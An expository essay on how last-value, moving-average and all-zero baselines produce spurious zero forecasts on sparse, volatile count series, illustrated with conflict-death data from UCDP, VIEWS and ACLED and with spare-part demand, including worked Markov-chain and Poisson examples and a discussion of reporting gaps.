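# Persistence baselines and spurious zero forecasts on sparse, volatile count series

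## Sparse, volatile counts and the simple forecasts used as baselines

A count series records a whole number for each period, such as the deaths in armed conflict in a region each month or the units of a spare part ordered each week. Many of the count series that governments and companies most want to forecast are sparse, meaning most periods are zero, and volatile, meaning the non-zero values vary greatly, often by orders of magnitude.

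Forecasters usually judge a model of such a series against a baseline, which is a simple forecast such as the last value repeated or the average of past values. On sparse series these baselines are often exactly zero, and a zero forecast then scores well on several common error measures. Zero is sometimes the right forecast, but in other cases it results only from how the baseline is calculated and hides a real chance of a large count, such as the deaths in a massacre or a surge in demand that empties a shelf.

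### Conflict deaths and spare parts

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) counts deaths in armed conflict, largely from news reports. The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), a forecasting project, arranges those counts into monthly series, one for each country and one for each cell of a grid whose squares are about 55 km wide near the equator. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) reports that 87% of country-months and 99% of grid-cell-months are zero. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 0.4% of the 13,110 cells covering Africa and the Middle East (about fifty cells) are non-zero in the average month.

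Death counts for the year differ enormously among the few non-zero cells, which include any cell with at least one death. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), which tests a forecasting model on the twelve months from August 2024, gives 8,814 deaths for one cell on the border between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Rwanda, and 7,296 and 6,926 for two cells in Israel and Palestine.

Over the same twelve months, 77 countries, or 40%, had at least one conflict death, so the yearly counts are much less sparse than the monthly counts, 87% of which are zero. Most of the difference comes from the choice of period, because a country with deaths in only one month has eleven zero months but no zero year. Longer periods also reduce sparsity in demand for spare parts. Kourentzes and Athanasopoulos, in *Elucidate structure in intermittent demand series*, used 5,000 monthly series of demand for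 aerospace parts, each 84 months long, in which 89.8% of periods are zero on average. After they added the months up into years, 11.8% of the series had no zero periods.

The demand literature calls series like these intermittent, though not all intermittent series are volatile. *Forecasting intermittent inventory demands* (Syntetos, Babai and Gardner, 2015) describes 4,076 lines of costume jewellery with a median gap between sales of 4.4 weeks. The typical line averaged only 1.2 units in the weeks when it sold anything. The paper also describes 3,055 electronics parts, which had a median gap of 2.6 months and quantities that varied far more. The typical part averaged 5.9 units per non-zero month, and the most extreme one averaged 5,366.

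### Measuring the gaps and the sizes

Because the two properties come apart, the literature measures them separately. The average interval between non-zero periods, $p$, captures sparsity. The squared coefficient of variation, $CV^2$, captures volatility, and it uses the non-zero values only:

$$p = \frac{\text{number of periods}}{\text{number of non-zero periods}}, \qquad CV^2 = \left(\frac{s}{m}\right)^2,$$

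where $m$ is the mean of the non-zero values and $s$ their standard deviation. A series with no empty periods has $p = 1$, and one whose non-zero values are all equal has $CV^2 = 0$.

The usual cut-offs are 1.32 for the interval ($p$) and 0.49 for the squared coefficient of variation ($CV^2$). They divide series into four classes: smooth (both low), erratic (short gaps, varied sizes), intermittent (long gaps, steady sizes) and lumpy (both high). Syntetos, Boylan and Croston (2005) derived the cut-offs in *On the categorization of demand patterns* as a rule for choosing a forecasting method. Among the candidates were Croston's method, which smooths the sizes and the gaps separately and divides the first by the second, and a corrected version that removes most of its upward bias. The paper derives and compares the theoretical mean squared errors of these two methods. For any realistic amount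 of smoothing, the corrected version has the lower error whenever $p$ exceeds 1.32 or $CV^2$ exceeds 0.49. When both values are below the cut-offs, neither method always has the lower error, and the paper assigns those series to Croston's original method.

So the cut-offs mark where one formula starts to outperform another. Svetunkov and Sroginis (2025), in *Why do zeroes happen?*, complain that practitioners now sort their series into the four classes but ignore the classes when they pick a method. The complaint is fair. An interval of 1.32 is also a poor definition of sparse, because it means that about 76% of periods are non-zero. The 3,000 automotive series on which Syntetos, Boylan and Croston tested the rule had average intervals between 1.04 and 2 months, so none was zero in more than half of its periods.

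The cut-offs are still in use all the same. Chin, Cheng and Gunawan (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Service*, apply them in a benchmark of 38 forecasting methods and give both measures for three sets of monthly series:

| Data | Share of zeros | Average interval | $CV^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Air Force spare parts | 90% | 8.65 | 0.63 |
| Parts under a live logistics contract | 70% | 4.04 | 2.46 |
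| Retail items from the M5 forecasting competition | 33% | 1.81 | 0.22 |

The retail items sell in two months out of three and are still above the 1.32 cutoff on average. The contract parts have fewer zeros than the Air Force parts and are much more volatile.

### An example series

Consider an invented series in which 80% of months are 0, 10% are 1, 6% are 5 and 4% are 50. The median is 0 and the mean is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.06 \times 5 + 0.04 \times 50 = 2.4$, of which the 50s contribute 2.0. The average interval between non-zero months is 5 months. The non-zero values have a mean of 12 and a variance of 364, so $CV^2 = 364/144 \approx 2.53$. The series is therefore lumpy, and its average interval and $CV^2$ are both fairly close to those of the contract parts.

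These are the true values, which a forecaster can't observe in a real series. Suppose the months are independent and the forecaster has 24 of them, the length of the histories in the automotive test. The chance that the record contains no 50 is $0.96^{24}$, about 38%. The only sizes left are then ones and fives, whose squared coefficient of variation is 0.6, so a highly volatile series looks only mildly volatile.

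The example series comes in two versions. In the independent version each month is a fresh draw, whatever happened the month before. The theory behind the 1.32 cut-off makes the same assumption about when demand occurs. In the clustered version, an empty month is followed by a non-zero one with probability 0.05, and a non-zero month by another with probability 0.8. The size of each non-zero month is still an independent draw, with the old proportions (half are 1, three in ten are 5, one in five are 50). In the long run the share of non-zero months is $0.05 / (0.05 + 0.2) = 0.2$, exactly as before, so the overall mean, the median, the average interval and $CV^2$ are the same in both versions. The outlook for the next month is not:

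| Outlook for next month | 0 | 1 | 5 | 50 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, after any month | 80% | 10% | 6% | 4% | 2.4 | 0 |
| Clustered, after an empty month | 95% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 1% | 0.6 | 0 |
| Clustered, after a non-zero month | 20% | 40% | 24% | 16% | 9.6 | 1 |

Quiet spells last 20 months on average in the clustered version and 5 in the independent one. Onsets, the non-zero months that follow a zero month, make up 4% of all months in the clustered version and 16% in the independent one. Neither of the standard measures reflects these differences.

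Conflict looks much more like the clustered version. Mittermaier and colleagues note that conflict recurs, that a place's history of violence tends to be the strongest predictor available, and that current systems are much better at finding places at risk than at predicting when violence will break out. Inventory researchers also use the clustered structure. Syntetos, Babai and Gardner tested a resampling method that estimates the same two switching probabilities from a part's history, simulates a run of empty and non-zero periods, and fills the non-zero ones with slightly perturbed sizes drawn from past demand.

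### Four baselines

Write $y_T$ for the latest observed count and $\hat{y}_{T+h}$ for the forecast $h$ periods after it. The last-value forecast, also known as persistence, the naive forecast or last observation carried forward, repeats the latest count for every future period:

$$\hat{y}_{T+h} = y_T .$$

The latest observed count can be more than a year older than the month being forecast. Teams in the 2023/24 VIEWS challenge had data up to April 2024 and forecast July 2024 to June 2025, so a last-value forecast for June 2025 repeated the count from fourteen months earlier.

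The historical-mean forecast averages the last $w$ observed counts:

$$\hat{y}_{T+h} = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{k=0}^{w-1} y_{T-k} .$$

With $w = 1$ the moving average is the last-value forecast, and with $w = T$ it is the average of all recorded values. The choice of $w$ varies in practice. The conflict-data organisation ACLED publishes forecasts of violent events. Its *CAST methodology* explains that the dashboard shows each forecast beside a moving average whose window the user sets, and suggests a window of one to three months for a place with a recent spike.

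The all-zero forecast ignores the data altogether:

$$\hat{y}_{T+h} = 0 \quad \text{for every unit and every } h .$$

The no-change forecast belongs to tasks in which the target is a change. Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi (2022), in *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition*, asked teams to predict the change in the logarithm of monthly deaths, with 1 added so that zeros have a logarithm. The no-change forecast for that target is

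$$\hat{\Delta}_h = 0, \qquad \text{where } \Delta_h = \ln(y_{T+h}+1) - \ln(y_T+1) .$$

A predicted change of zero means a predicted count of $y_T$, so this is the last-value forecast expressed as a change. The change in form matters because the forecast is now zero everywhere, even in the middle of a war.

A baseline helps readers interpret an error score. *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition* reports a machine-learning benchmark with a mean squared error of 0.747 on countries and 0.049 on grid cells. The second figure is about fifteen times smaller because the grid has more zeros, so it does not show that grid cells are easier to forecast well. Comparing a model's error with that of a simple forecast on the same data at least shows whether the extra variables and computing reduced the error.

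That depends on which simple forecast is used, though. Almost all the entries in that competition beat the organisers' machine-learning benchmarks on most measures, but Hegre and colleagues later wrote that the no-change model beat most entries on common measures. The first comparison alone would suggest that the field was in good shape. The second is harder to interpret, because a baseline that predicts zero everywhere can win when the models are poor or when the scoring method favours zeros.

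Some researchers leave such baselines out. Kourentzes and Athanasopoulos dropped the last-value forecast because it would be zero for most of their aerospace parts, and the all-zero forecast because it has no practical value. A planner cannot use the all-zero forecast to decide how many parts to stock, but it is still useful as a diagnostic, because a score on which it does well should be used with care.

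### Justified and spurious zeros

A zero forecast is justified when the question was about the median and a zero is more likely than not, because the median of a count is then 0. In the independent example series 80% of months are empty, so anyone asked for the median should answer 0 every month. (The median is also the number that minimises expected absolute error, so it is the right answer under that score too.)

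A zero forecast is spurious when the method's arithmetic or a gap in the data produced it, even though the evidence implies a chance of non-zero counts that matters for the forecast's use. After an empty month in the same independent series, the last-value forecast is 0, which equals the median. But if the counts are orders for a part and a storekeeper reads the forecast as average monthly use, they will plan on 0 and run out, because the average is 2.4. In the clustered version, the month just before the forecast matters as well. After an empty month, 0 is a correct median, though there is a 1% chance of a count of 50. After a non-zero month, the median is 1 and the mean is 9.6, so an all-zero forecast is wrong as either a median or a mean.

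A single number can convey little about a forecast, because very different forecasts can have the same mean. Hegre and colleagues illustrate this with one forecast that gives a 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of 120, and another that gives a 40% chance of no deaths and a 60% chance of one. They state that both have a mean of 1.2. This is correct for the first forecast ($0.01 \times 120 = 1.2$), but the second has a mean of 0.6. The example works if the second forecast gives a 60% chance of two deaths instead of one, since $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$.

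In the repaired version, the mean does not distinguish a small chance of a massacre from a likely minor clash. The median does, but it is 0 for the first forecast and 2 for the second, which is the wrong order for anyone preparing for massacres. Zero is a correct median for the first forecast, but it leaves out the only outcome worth a warning. The same authors observe that tension can build for a long time before it erupts, so point forecasts tend to cluster around no violence in the places where early warnings are most useful.

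Users differ in how large a chance of demand has to be before it matters. The logistics operator in the study by Chin and colleagues can complete an order only if every part in it is available. When the researchers replayed 20,330 real orders, the methods that ranked better on forecast error tended to rank worse on completed orders, with a rank correlation of −0.555 across the 38 methods. Forecasts that were too high in months without demand added error, but they also put parts in stock. Even a modest chance of demand therefore matters to this operator, and a zero forecast that scores very well on error can still cause orders to fail.

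The zeros in the record need checking too. Svetunkov and Sroginis separate natural zeros, which occur when nobody wants the product, from artificial zeros, which occur when the shop is closed, the shelf is empty or someone makes a recording error. Conflict data can also contain artificial zeros, because a killing that no reporter could reach may go uncounted. A last-value forecast repeats either kind of zero. If a part is sold out one month and the system records no sales, the forecast for the next month is zero even though customers were asking for the part.

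## How last-value and historical-mean forecasts arrive at zero

### An empty latest month

A last-value forecast is zero whenever the latest month has a count of zero. This happens 80% of the time in both the independent and clustered versions of the example series.

The month before an onset is always empty, so the forecast misses every onset, and a longer record does not help. Onsets make up 80% of non-zero months in the independent version and 20% in the clustered version, and the one-month-ahead forecast is zero for all of them.

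Real conflict seems to fall between the two. In *Conflict Forecasting via Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes*, Basarkar, Kendall and colleagues (2026) sorted UCDP's monthly death counts into four states: peace (no deaths this month or last), escalation (deaths this month but not last), war (deaths in both months) and de-escalation (deaths last month but not this month). They estimated the rates of transition between states for each of 86 countries, then averaged them. At those average rates, about 28% of months are non-zero in the long run, and 36% of those are onsets. These figures are too high for a typical country because the study excludes countries with almost unbroken peace.

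By the same rates, a last-value forecast of zero is least safe when made in a country's first quiet month. The forecast drops to zero immediately, but the chance of deaths in the next month is still 34.7%, compared with 10.5% for a country at peace. The clustered example understates this risk because its chance of an onset is 5% after any empty month, however short the lull.

### Empty windows

Counts cannot be negative, so a historical mean is exactly zero only if every month in its window is empty. For a window of $w$ months, this has probability $0.8^w$ in the independent version. In the clustered version, the first month is empty with probability 0.8, and each later month is empty with probability 0.95 if the month before it was, which gives $0.8 \times 0.95^{\,w-1}$.

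| Window | Chance it is empty, independent | Chance it is empty, clustered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 80% | 80% |
| 3 months | 51% | 72% |
| 12 months | 7% | 46% |
| 24 months | 0.5% | 25% |
| 60 months | almost nil | 4% |

Both versions have the same share of empty months, but the mean of a year of data is almost never exactly zero in the independent version and is zero almost half the time in the clustered one. The share of zeros in a dataset is therefore a poor guide to how often a historical mean will be zero.

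Suppose the past year was empty and the forecast is zero. In the clustered version, the coming months depend only on the latest month, so the chance of at least one non-zero month in the next twelve is $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or about 46%. This nearly equals the chance of an empty window, but only by coincidence. The chance of at least one month with a count of 50 is about 24%. The expected total for the year is about 22 events, so zero is too low by that amount if read as an average. Zero is still the median total, because there is a 54% chance that the whole year stays empty.

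An empty year is much rarer in the independent version, but the expected total for the year after it is higher. The gap there is due to chance alone, so the next twelve months have a 93% chance of including at least one non-zero month and an expected total of 28.8, the same as after any other year.

### Rounding, medians and trends

Rounding adds many more zeros. A twelve-month mean rounds to zero whenever the year's total is below 6. In the independent version, 7% of windows are empty, but 34% have a total below 6. In the clustered version, 46% are empty and 57% have a total below 6. Software can add more zeros, because converting a decimal to an integer often drops the fraction and turns a mean of 0.9 into 0. The VIEWS challenge asked for forecasts as whole-number samples, so any team whose model produced decimals had to convert them.

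Some forecasters summarise the window by its median instead. The median of twelve months is zero whenever seven or more are empty, which is true of 98% of windows in the independent version. The mode, the most common value, can be zero even when most months have events. For example, a year with five empty months, four 1s, two 5s and a 50 has a mode of 0, a median of 1 and a mean of 5.3.

Forecasters who use models that simulate many possible futures face the same choice at the last step. Randahl and Vegelius (2024), in *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models*, note that either the mean or the median of the simulated values can serve as a point forecast. In the clustered version, a perfect simulation of the month after an empty one would have a mean of 0.6 and a median of 0, so the median forecast would omit a risk that the simulation includes.

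Methods that follow a trend can also forecast zero while events continue. Kourentzes and Athanasopoulos describe a method that fits a trend to intermittent demand and whose forecasts can fall quickly to zero once it detects a decline, even though the product is still selling. They argue that falling demand should appear as longer gaps between orders, with the series staying intermittent, and that the trend is better estimated from quarterly or yearly totals.

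### Months that only look empty

A last-value forecast depends entirely on the latest month, which is usually the least complete. In *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data*, Razakason, Racek and colleagues (2026) downloaded ACLED's records for Africa every Sunday for eleven months and noted when each event first appeared. The week of 17 June 2024 had 445 events in the 30 June data and 870 in the December version. About 84% of all events were in the database after 20 weeks and about 90% after 100 weeks, though bulk uploads of old events account for much of the late reporting.

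Reporting delays make the last value too low in a country with hundreds of events a month, and can make it zero in a sparse series. If each event independently has a 50% chance of being in the database when the forecaster downloads it, a region with one event that month has a 50% chance of showing zero events, and a region with three has a 12.5% chance. Deadlier events tend to enter the database sooner, so a massacre is less likely to be missing than a small clash, and death counts are probably more complete than event counts. Delays also vary by country. Most of Sudan's events appear within five weeks, whereas in Cameroon the chance of a report peaks around week 13, when a monthly last-value forecast is already based on a later month.

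UCDP's monthly data are provisional too. Högbladh (2026) explains in the *UCDP Candidate Events Dataset Codebook* that the annual release drops some of the monthly events and adds others, so monthly counts can be too high or too low. According to the codebook, UCDP also gives a low, a best and a high estimate of deaths for each event, and the best estimate can be 0 while the high one is positive, for instance when the main source is plausible but possibly biased. The VIEWS target uses the best estimate, so a month whose only event is of this kind enters the series as zero, even though the reports support at least one death.

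Tests on past years can hide the problem. The VIEWS challenge had UCDP's final data for its test years, 2018 to 2023, but its live forecasts had to start from the provisional data for April 2024. A last-value forecast may therefore repeat more false zeros in live use than in testing.

### How the horizon weakens the last value

Even a correctly recorded zero loses its value as evidence over time. The clustered version is a two-state Markov chain, which means that the chance of a non-zero month depends only on whether the month before was zero or non-zero. To project such a chain forward, a forecaster multiplies the current probabilities by the matrix of switching probabilities once for each month ahead. With two states the result has a short formula. The chance of a non-zero month $h$ months ahead is

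$$0.2\,(1 - 0.75^h) \ \text{ after an empty month}, \qquad 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.75^h \ \text{ after a non-zero month},$$

where 0.75 is the difference between the two one-month chances, 0.8 and 0.05. Weighting the two cases by how often they occur gives the chance that the future month is in the same state as the latest one, $0.68 + 0.32 \times 0.75^h$. Two unrelated months would match 68% of the time, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$.

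| Months ahead | Non-zero, after an empty month | Non-zero, after a non-zero month | Same state as latest month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 80.0% | 92.0% |
| 3 | 11.6% | 53.8% | 81.5% |
| 6 | 16.4% | 34.2% | 73.7% |
| 12 | 19.4% | 22.5% | 69.0% |
| 14 | 19.6% | 21.4% | 68.6% |

Whether the latest month was empty is very informative one month ahead but nearly useless at twelve months, where the 69% agreement comes almost entirely from most months being empty. From four months ahead, the chance of any events is below one half even after a non-zero month, so the median is 0.

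The official last-value benchmark in the VIEWS challenge forecasts only three to fourteen months ahead. For the test years, Hegre and colleagues took the October count and repeated it for every month of the next calendar year, which matches the gap in the live forecasts. An October with no events therefore produced twelve zeros, although in the clustered example about two of those twelve months would have events on average. Because of this gap, beating the benchmark does not show that a model beats persistence one month ahead, where persistence is strongest.

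In a chain with fixed switching rates, the latest state may lose its influence on the forecast too quickly. When Basarkar and colleagues projected their estimated chains forward, the forecasts soon approached the long-run mix of states. Ethiopia and the Central African Republic both had conflict in the latest month, yet the chains mostly predicted peace a year later. A second method, which evaluates possible futures by comparing them with rearrangements of the country's own past, mostly predicted continued conflict, which the researchers found more consistent with the two countries' histories. The estimated chains also assign zero probability to any switch that is absent from the record, which matters most for units with no history of events.

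Some models return to zero at long horizons by design. *The Currents of Conflict* (von der Maase, 2025) fits smooth curves to past violence with Gaussian processes, which return to a preset average, by convention zero, once the data are too far away to be informative. The forecasts do not extend far enough for this to matter much to the long-term curve, but the short-term curve soon falls back to zero because of the modeller's setting, not because of any evidence about the place.

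### A Poisson distribution around zero

Contests that score probability forecasts need a distribution from every baseline, and the last value is only a number. The VIEWS organisers solved this with the Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts whose single parameter $\lambda$ is both its mean and its variance. They set $\lambda$ to the last observed value and drew samples. The chance of a count $k$ is then

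$$P(Y = k) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!} .$$

If the last value is 0, then $\lambda = 0$, the chance of a zero is exactly 1 and every sample is 0. The forecast is written as a probability distribution but contains no uncertainty, and for that unit it is identical to the all-zero forecast. Mittermaier and colleagues compared their models with the same benchmark on the grid, where the last value is zero for nearly all cells. The benchmark gives those cells no chance of conflict. This is nearly always right, since most cells never see conflict, but a desert cell and a front-line cell in its first quiet month get the same forecast.

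One reported death sets $\lambda = 1$, which raises the forecast chance of at least one event from 0 to 63% in every month of the forecast. In the clustered example, the true chance twelve months ahead is 19.4% after an empty month and 22.5% after a non-zero one. The Poisson forecast is also far too narrow when the last value is large. With $\lambda = 50$, it gives an empty month a chance of about $2 \times 10^{-22}$, whereas the true chance is 20% one month ahead and 77% twelve months ahead.

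The organisers offered the same conversion to teams that submitted a single number per month, and warned that it probably understates uncertainty. For a submitted zero, it removes all uncertainty. Another of their benchmarks uses the past twelve monthly counts as the forecast distribution, so it puts all its probability on zero only when all twelve counts are zero. In the clustered version this happens 46% of the time instead of 80%, which still leaves many spurious zeros. Other methods give non-zero counts some probability even after twelve months of zeros.

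### Carrying a spike forward

The last-value rule, which forecasts a year of zeros after one quiet month, forecasts far too high after a very bad one. If the latest count in the example series is 50, the forecast is 50 for each of the next twelve months, or 600 in all. The expected total is 28.8 in the independent version and about 57 in the clustered one. Clustering closes little of the gap because it makes non-zero months follow each other without making large months follow large months. After a 50, the chance of another 50 is 16% in the next month and under 5% a year later.

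Spikes are rare in any single series, but a dataset with many series nearly always contains some. Among a hundred copies of the example, four would be expected to be at 50 in any given month. Those four would account for 200 of the 240 events that last-value forecasts predict for each later month. The total of 240 is correct on average because the forecasts that are far too high offset the many zeros. A check across the whole dataset would therefore show no bias, even though the forecasts for individual series are badly wrong in both directions. A spike carried forward can also dominate an average error, as happened to the VIEWS benchmark in 2023.

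A historical mean spreads a spike across the whole window. If one month in a 12-month window has a count of 50 and the rest have zero, the forecast is 4.2, and it stays there until the spike leaves the window. The forecast then drops to exactly zero, even though no new event occurred that month.

More elaborate models can also carry past violence forward. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares forecasts for the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023. The VIEWS model's forecast closely followed the previous year's deaths, slightly blurred across neighbouring cells. It predicted more than seven deaths in 19 cells, but only 7 cells had that many. ShapeFinder, a model that finds similar past sequences and averages what followed them, predicted 8 such cells. This is one example, not a systematic comparison, but a forecast tied to last year's map would produce this pattern.

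### How long dependence lasts in conflict data

A last-value forecast needs counts to resemble each other over the forecast horizon, and there is a simple threshold for how much. If a series has a stable mean and variance $\sigma^2$, and the correlation between counts $h$ months apart is $\rho_h$, the expected squared errors are

$$\text{last value: } 2\sigma^2(1 - \rho_h), \qquad \text{long-run mean: } \sigma^2 .$$

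The last value has a lower expected squared error than the mean only if its correlation with the value being forecast exceeds 0.5. In the clustered example, the correlation between neighbouring months is 0.75 for whether any events occur but only 0.18 for the counts, because the sizes of the nonzero counts are independent. Even one month ahead, the last value has an expected squared error of 157, compared with 96 for the mean.

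Daily deaths in the Syrian war show the same weakness. *Correlations and forecast of death tolls in the Syrian conflict* (Fujita, Shinomoto and Rocha, 2016) covers the five provinces with the most deaths and reports positive correlations that lasted a few days. Its forecasts were fitted to 600 days of data and tested on the next 600, using the logarithm of deaths plus one. In all five provinces, repeating the previous day's value did worse than predicting the average of the first 600 days. The mean squared errors were 0.717 for the last value and 0.552 for the average in Damascus, and 1.173 and 0.711 in Homs. By the formula above, the five pairs of errors imply day-to-day correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.35. These series are not sparse, with typical tolls of about 5 to 20 deaths a day, so days without deaths do not explain why the last value did worse.

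*Linear Temporal Structure and Short-Term Persistence of Conflict Activity* (Ahn and Lee, 2026) reports that daily changes in a seven-day average of conflict activity stay positively correlated for only about two to six days in 14 Middle Eastern countries. Conflict itself can stay intense for years while its daily ups and downs cancel out within a week. The averaging also accounts for part of the result, because each daily count enters one change with a plus sign and the change seven days later with a minus sign, which pushes the correlation below zero at a lag of about seven days. The levels seem to persist much longer than the changes. In ten of the 14 countries, the weekly counts drifted so much that Ahn and Lee had to model week-to-week changes instead.

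Von der Maase's model of monthly data on small African grid cells has a short-term trend that helps predict conflict about four months ahead and a long-term trend that helps predict it about 122 months, or ten years, ahead. When the model includes violence in neighbouring cells, the figures become about 7 and 75 months. These estimates apply to places with sustained conflict, because the model was fitted only to cells that had at least eight months of conflict in some year. Von der Maase left out the many cells with no conflict because their constant zeros would have made dependence appear to last too long.

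If that is right, a last-value forecast of zero uses the wrong part of the record. After four months the latest count has little predictive value, while violence from several years ago still raises the risk. A long historical mean retains that older information, most of which a twelve-month window discards.

Evidence for the slow component is weaker in year-to-year data from a single country. *Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Conflict Occurrence and Fatalities in Ethiopia* (2025) uses events from 1997 to 2024 to estimate year-to-year correlations of 0.10 for whether conflict occurs (95% interval −0.65 to 0.26) and 0.17 for deaths (−0.28 to 0.43). With only 28 years of data, these estimates are compatible with either no dependence or a moderate amount.

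## Regions with no recorded history

Every baseline so far started from a region's past counts. Some regions have none, and software often gives them a zero anyway. A zero in a forecasting table can mean that reporters watched the region and found it quiet, that events happened and nobody recorded them, or that the region was never in the training table. The zero is evidence of low risk only in the first case.

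### How a blank becomes a zero

Event datasets contain rows only for recorded events, so a month without any has no row. Mueller, Rauh and Seimon (2024), in *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics*, note that UCDP does not code zeros. They fill the gaps with zeros wherever UCDP's data are available and the country is independent. Anyone who uses such data needs a similar rule, but the forecaster then supplies the zeros, not UCDP's coders.

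Mueller and colleagues include an event in their grid data only if its location is known to about district level. They therefore leave out any killing that UCDP can place only in a province or country, so the cell where it happened can have a count of zero.

Suppose a forecaster wants a twelve-month mean for three regions. Region A had reporters all year and no events. In region B, the only reporter left at the end of a quiet March, and seven events followed. Region C became a separate district this month, so the training table does not include it. The forecaster joins the event file to a list of region-months and fills the blanks with 0. They then average each region's monthly counts, join the averages to the list of regions that need a forecast, and fill the blanks with 0 again.

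| Region | Events in the year | Events on file | Series after the first fill | Baseline after the second fill | Months observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | twelve zeros | 0 | 12 |
| B | 7 | 0 | twelve zeros | 0 | 3 |
| C | unknown | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

Readers can't distinguish the regions using the baselines alone. They also need the number of observed months, which many tables omit. Region C's zero comes entirely from the second fill. With no observed months, its mean is 0/0, which is undefined, and a last-value forecast has nothing to repeat. Filling that cell with 0 gives region C the all-zero forecast, labeled as a mean or last-value forecast.

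Common tools fill gaps with 0 by default. Autopilot, Amazon Web Services' (AWS) tool for building forecasting models automatically, puts 0 in the gaps of the target column unless the user picks another value, according to AWS's *Time-series datasets format and missing values filling methods*. This includes gaps at the end of a series, where a last-value forecast gets its value. Filling with 0 can bias forecasts downwards if the item was out of stock, according to the same page. One alternative is to fill with the median of the last 64 entries, but on a series that is 80% zeros the median is almost certainly zero too.

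Marking gaps as missing does not always prevent false zeros. In pandas, a Python library for data tables, the sum of a column with only missing values is 0, a default that dates from *Version 0.22.0* (2017). A forecaster who had marked region B's nine silent months as missing would still get a total of 0 for July to September. The setting `min_count=1` returns a missing value instead. McKinney (2017), in *Feedback request for return value of empty or all-NA sum*, pointed out that grouped sums behave the same way, so a category with no data gets a total of 0. Region C would also get a total of 0 if it were in the list of categories.

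Forecasters should either leave a missing baseline as missing or replace it with a fallback. If they leave it missing, they must also exclude that region from the model's average error, so that both averages cover the same regions. If they use a fallback, they should state the rule and how many regions it applied to.

The FBI's traditional method for estimating yearly crime totals is an example of a stated rule. If a police agency reported for at least three months, the FBI scaled its total up to twelve. If it reported for fewer, the FBI used the crime rate of agencies serving similar populations. Anyone can check a stated rule, and this one has a flaw on sparse data. Region B, with zero counts for three months, would get 0 × 12/3 = 0. Region C, which has less data, would get a better estimate because the rule would use the rate of its peers.

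### What event data miss

Region B is common in conflict data. Weidmann (2015), in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, compared a military record of nearly all insurgent attacks in Afghanistan with the attacks that appeared in international news. Attacks in places with cellphone coverage were more likely to make the news, so some places without it looked peaceful when they were not. Cellphone coverage seemed to increase violence in the news data but had no effect in the military data. The forecasts of a model trained on the news data would partly reflect cellphone coverage.

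*The underreported death toll of wars* (Vesco, Randahl and colleagues, 2024) cites Weidmann's finding that international news covered only 28.5% of deadly insurgent attacks in 2008. If each attack had an independent 28.5% chance of coverage, a district would have a 72% chance of an empty record after one attack, 37% after three and 19% after five. The true chances after several attacks are probably higher, because nearby attacks are affected by the same lack of phones and journalists. But UCDP also uses local news and reports from NGOs, so it should miss fewer attacks than international news alone.

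Vesco and colleagues asked UCDP's own coders how far recorded death tolls fall short of the true ones. The coders' answers imply that the true toll is on average about 100% higher for an event recorded with one death and about 30% higher for an event recorded with 100 deaths. The resulting correction is useful for known events, but the study deliberately leaves out events that no source reported, so a month with no recorded events stays at zero.

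Reporting can also stop abruptly. In June 2025 ACLED, which keeps a public list of its gaps, lost a partner that had supplied about 65% of its events in Benin, mainly from three northern departments. A sharp fall in those departments' counts after that date may be unrelated to any change in the fighting. In Somalia, by contrast, a new local network began supplying information in June 2025 and raised the weekly number of recorded events by about 50%, which a model could easily treat as an escalation. In Nigeria, ACLED lost the source of about 20% of events in March 2025 and did not publish replacement data for March to September until March 2026.

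ACLED's reporting delays also vary with the political regime. Razakason and colleagues found that events in African democracies entered ACLED's database faster than events in closed autocracies, while events in electoral autocracies, which hold elections without being democratic, entered more slowly than in closed ones. They also found longer delays where journalists censor themselves less. They tentatively explain this surprising result by suggesting that heavy self-censorship may suppress reports completely instead of delaying them. The study left out eight countries with fewer than ten events in 2023, where one missing report is most likely to turn a month's count into a zero.

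The same confusion occurs in crime data. Maltz (2006), in *Analysis of Missingness in UCR Crime Data*, studied the monthly crime counts that police agencies send to the FBI. The files had no marker to distinguish a missing month from a month without crime. The agencies serving the most people had the least missing data, so the gaps were concentrated in small places, where a true zero is also most believable.

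### Events not yet seen

A part cannot sell before its launch, so a forecaster who knows the launch date can put the chance of an earlier sale at 0. No run of months without sales, however long, can justify a probability of 0. Cromwell's rule is to avoid assigning a probability of exactly 0 to anything that could happen. A forecaster who breaks it receives an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score if the event occurs.

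A run of empty months does limit how large the chance can plausibly be. Let $q$ be the chance of an event in any month, and suppose the months are independent. The chance of $n$ empty months in a row is $(1-q)^n$, which shrinks as $q$ grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of $q$ at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

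The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3 and $\ln(1-q)$ is close to $-q$ when $q$ is small. After 12 empty months it gives 0.25, while the exact bound is 0.22. After 120 months both are about 0.025.

Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule of three to surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations with no major injuries to blood vessels. Those results were compatible with a risk as high as 4 in 1,000 in a larger series, or 12 in 100 in a smaller one.

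In the independent example series, the true chance of a non-zero month is 20%, and even a full year of zeros does not rule out a chance that high. The rule also applies to large counts. After 24 months without a count of 50, the upper bound on the monthly chance of one is about 12%, three times the true 4%.

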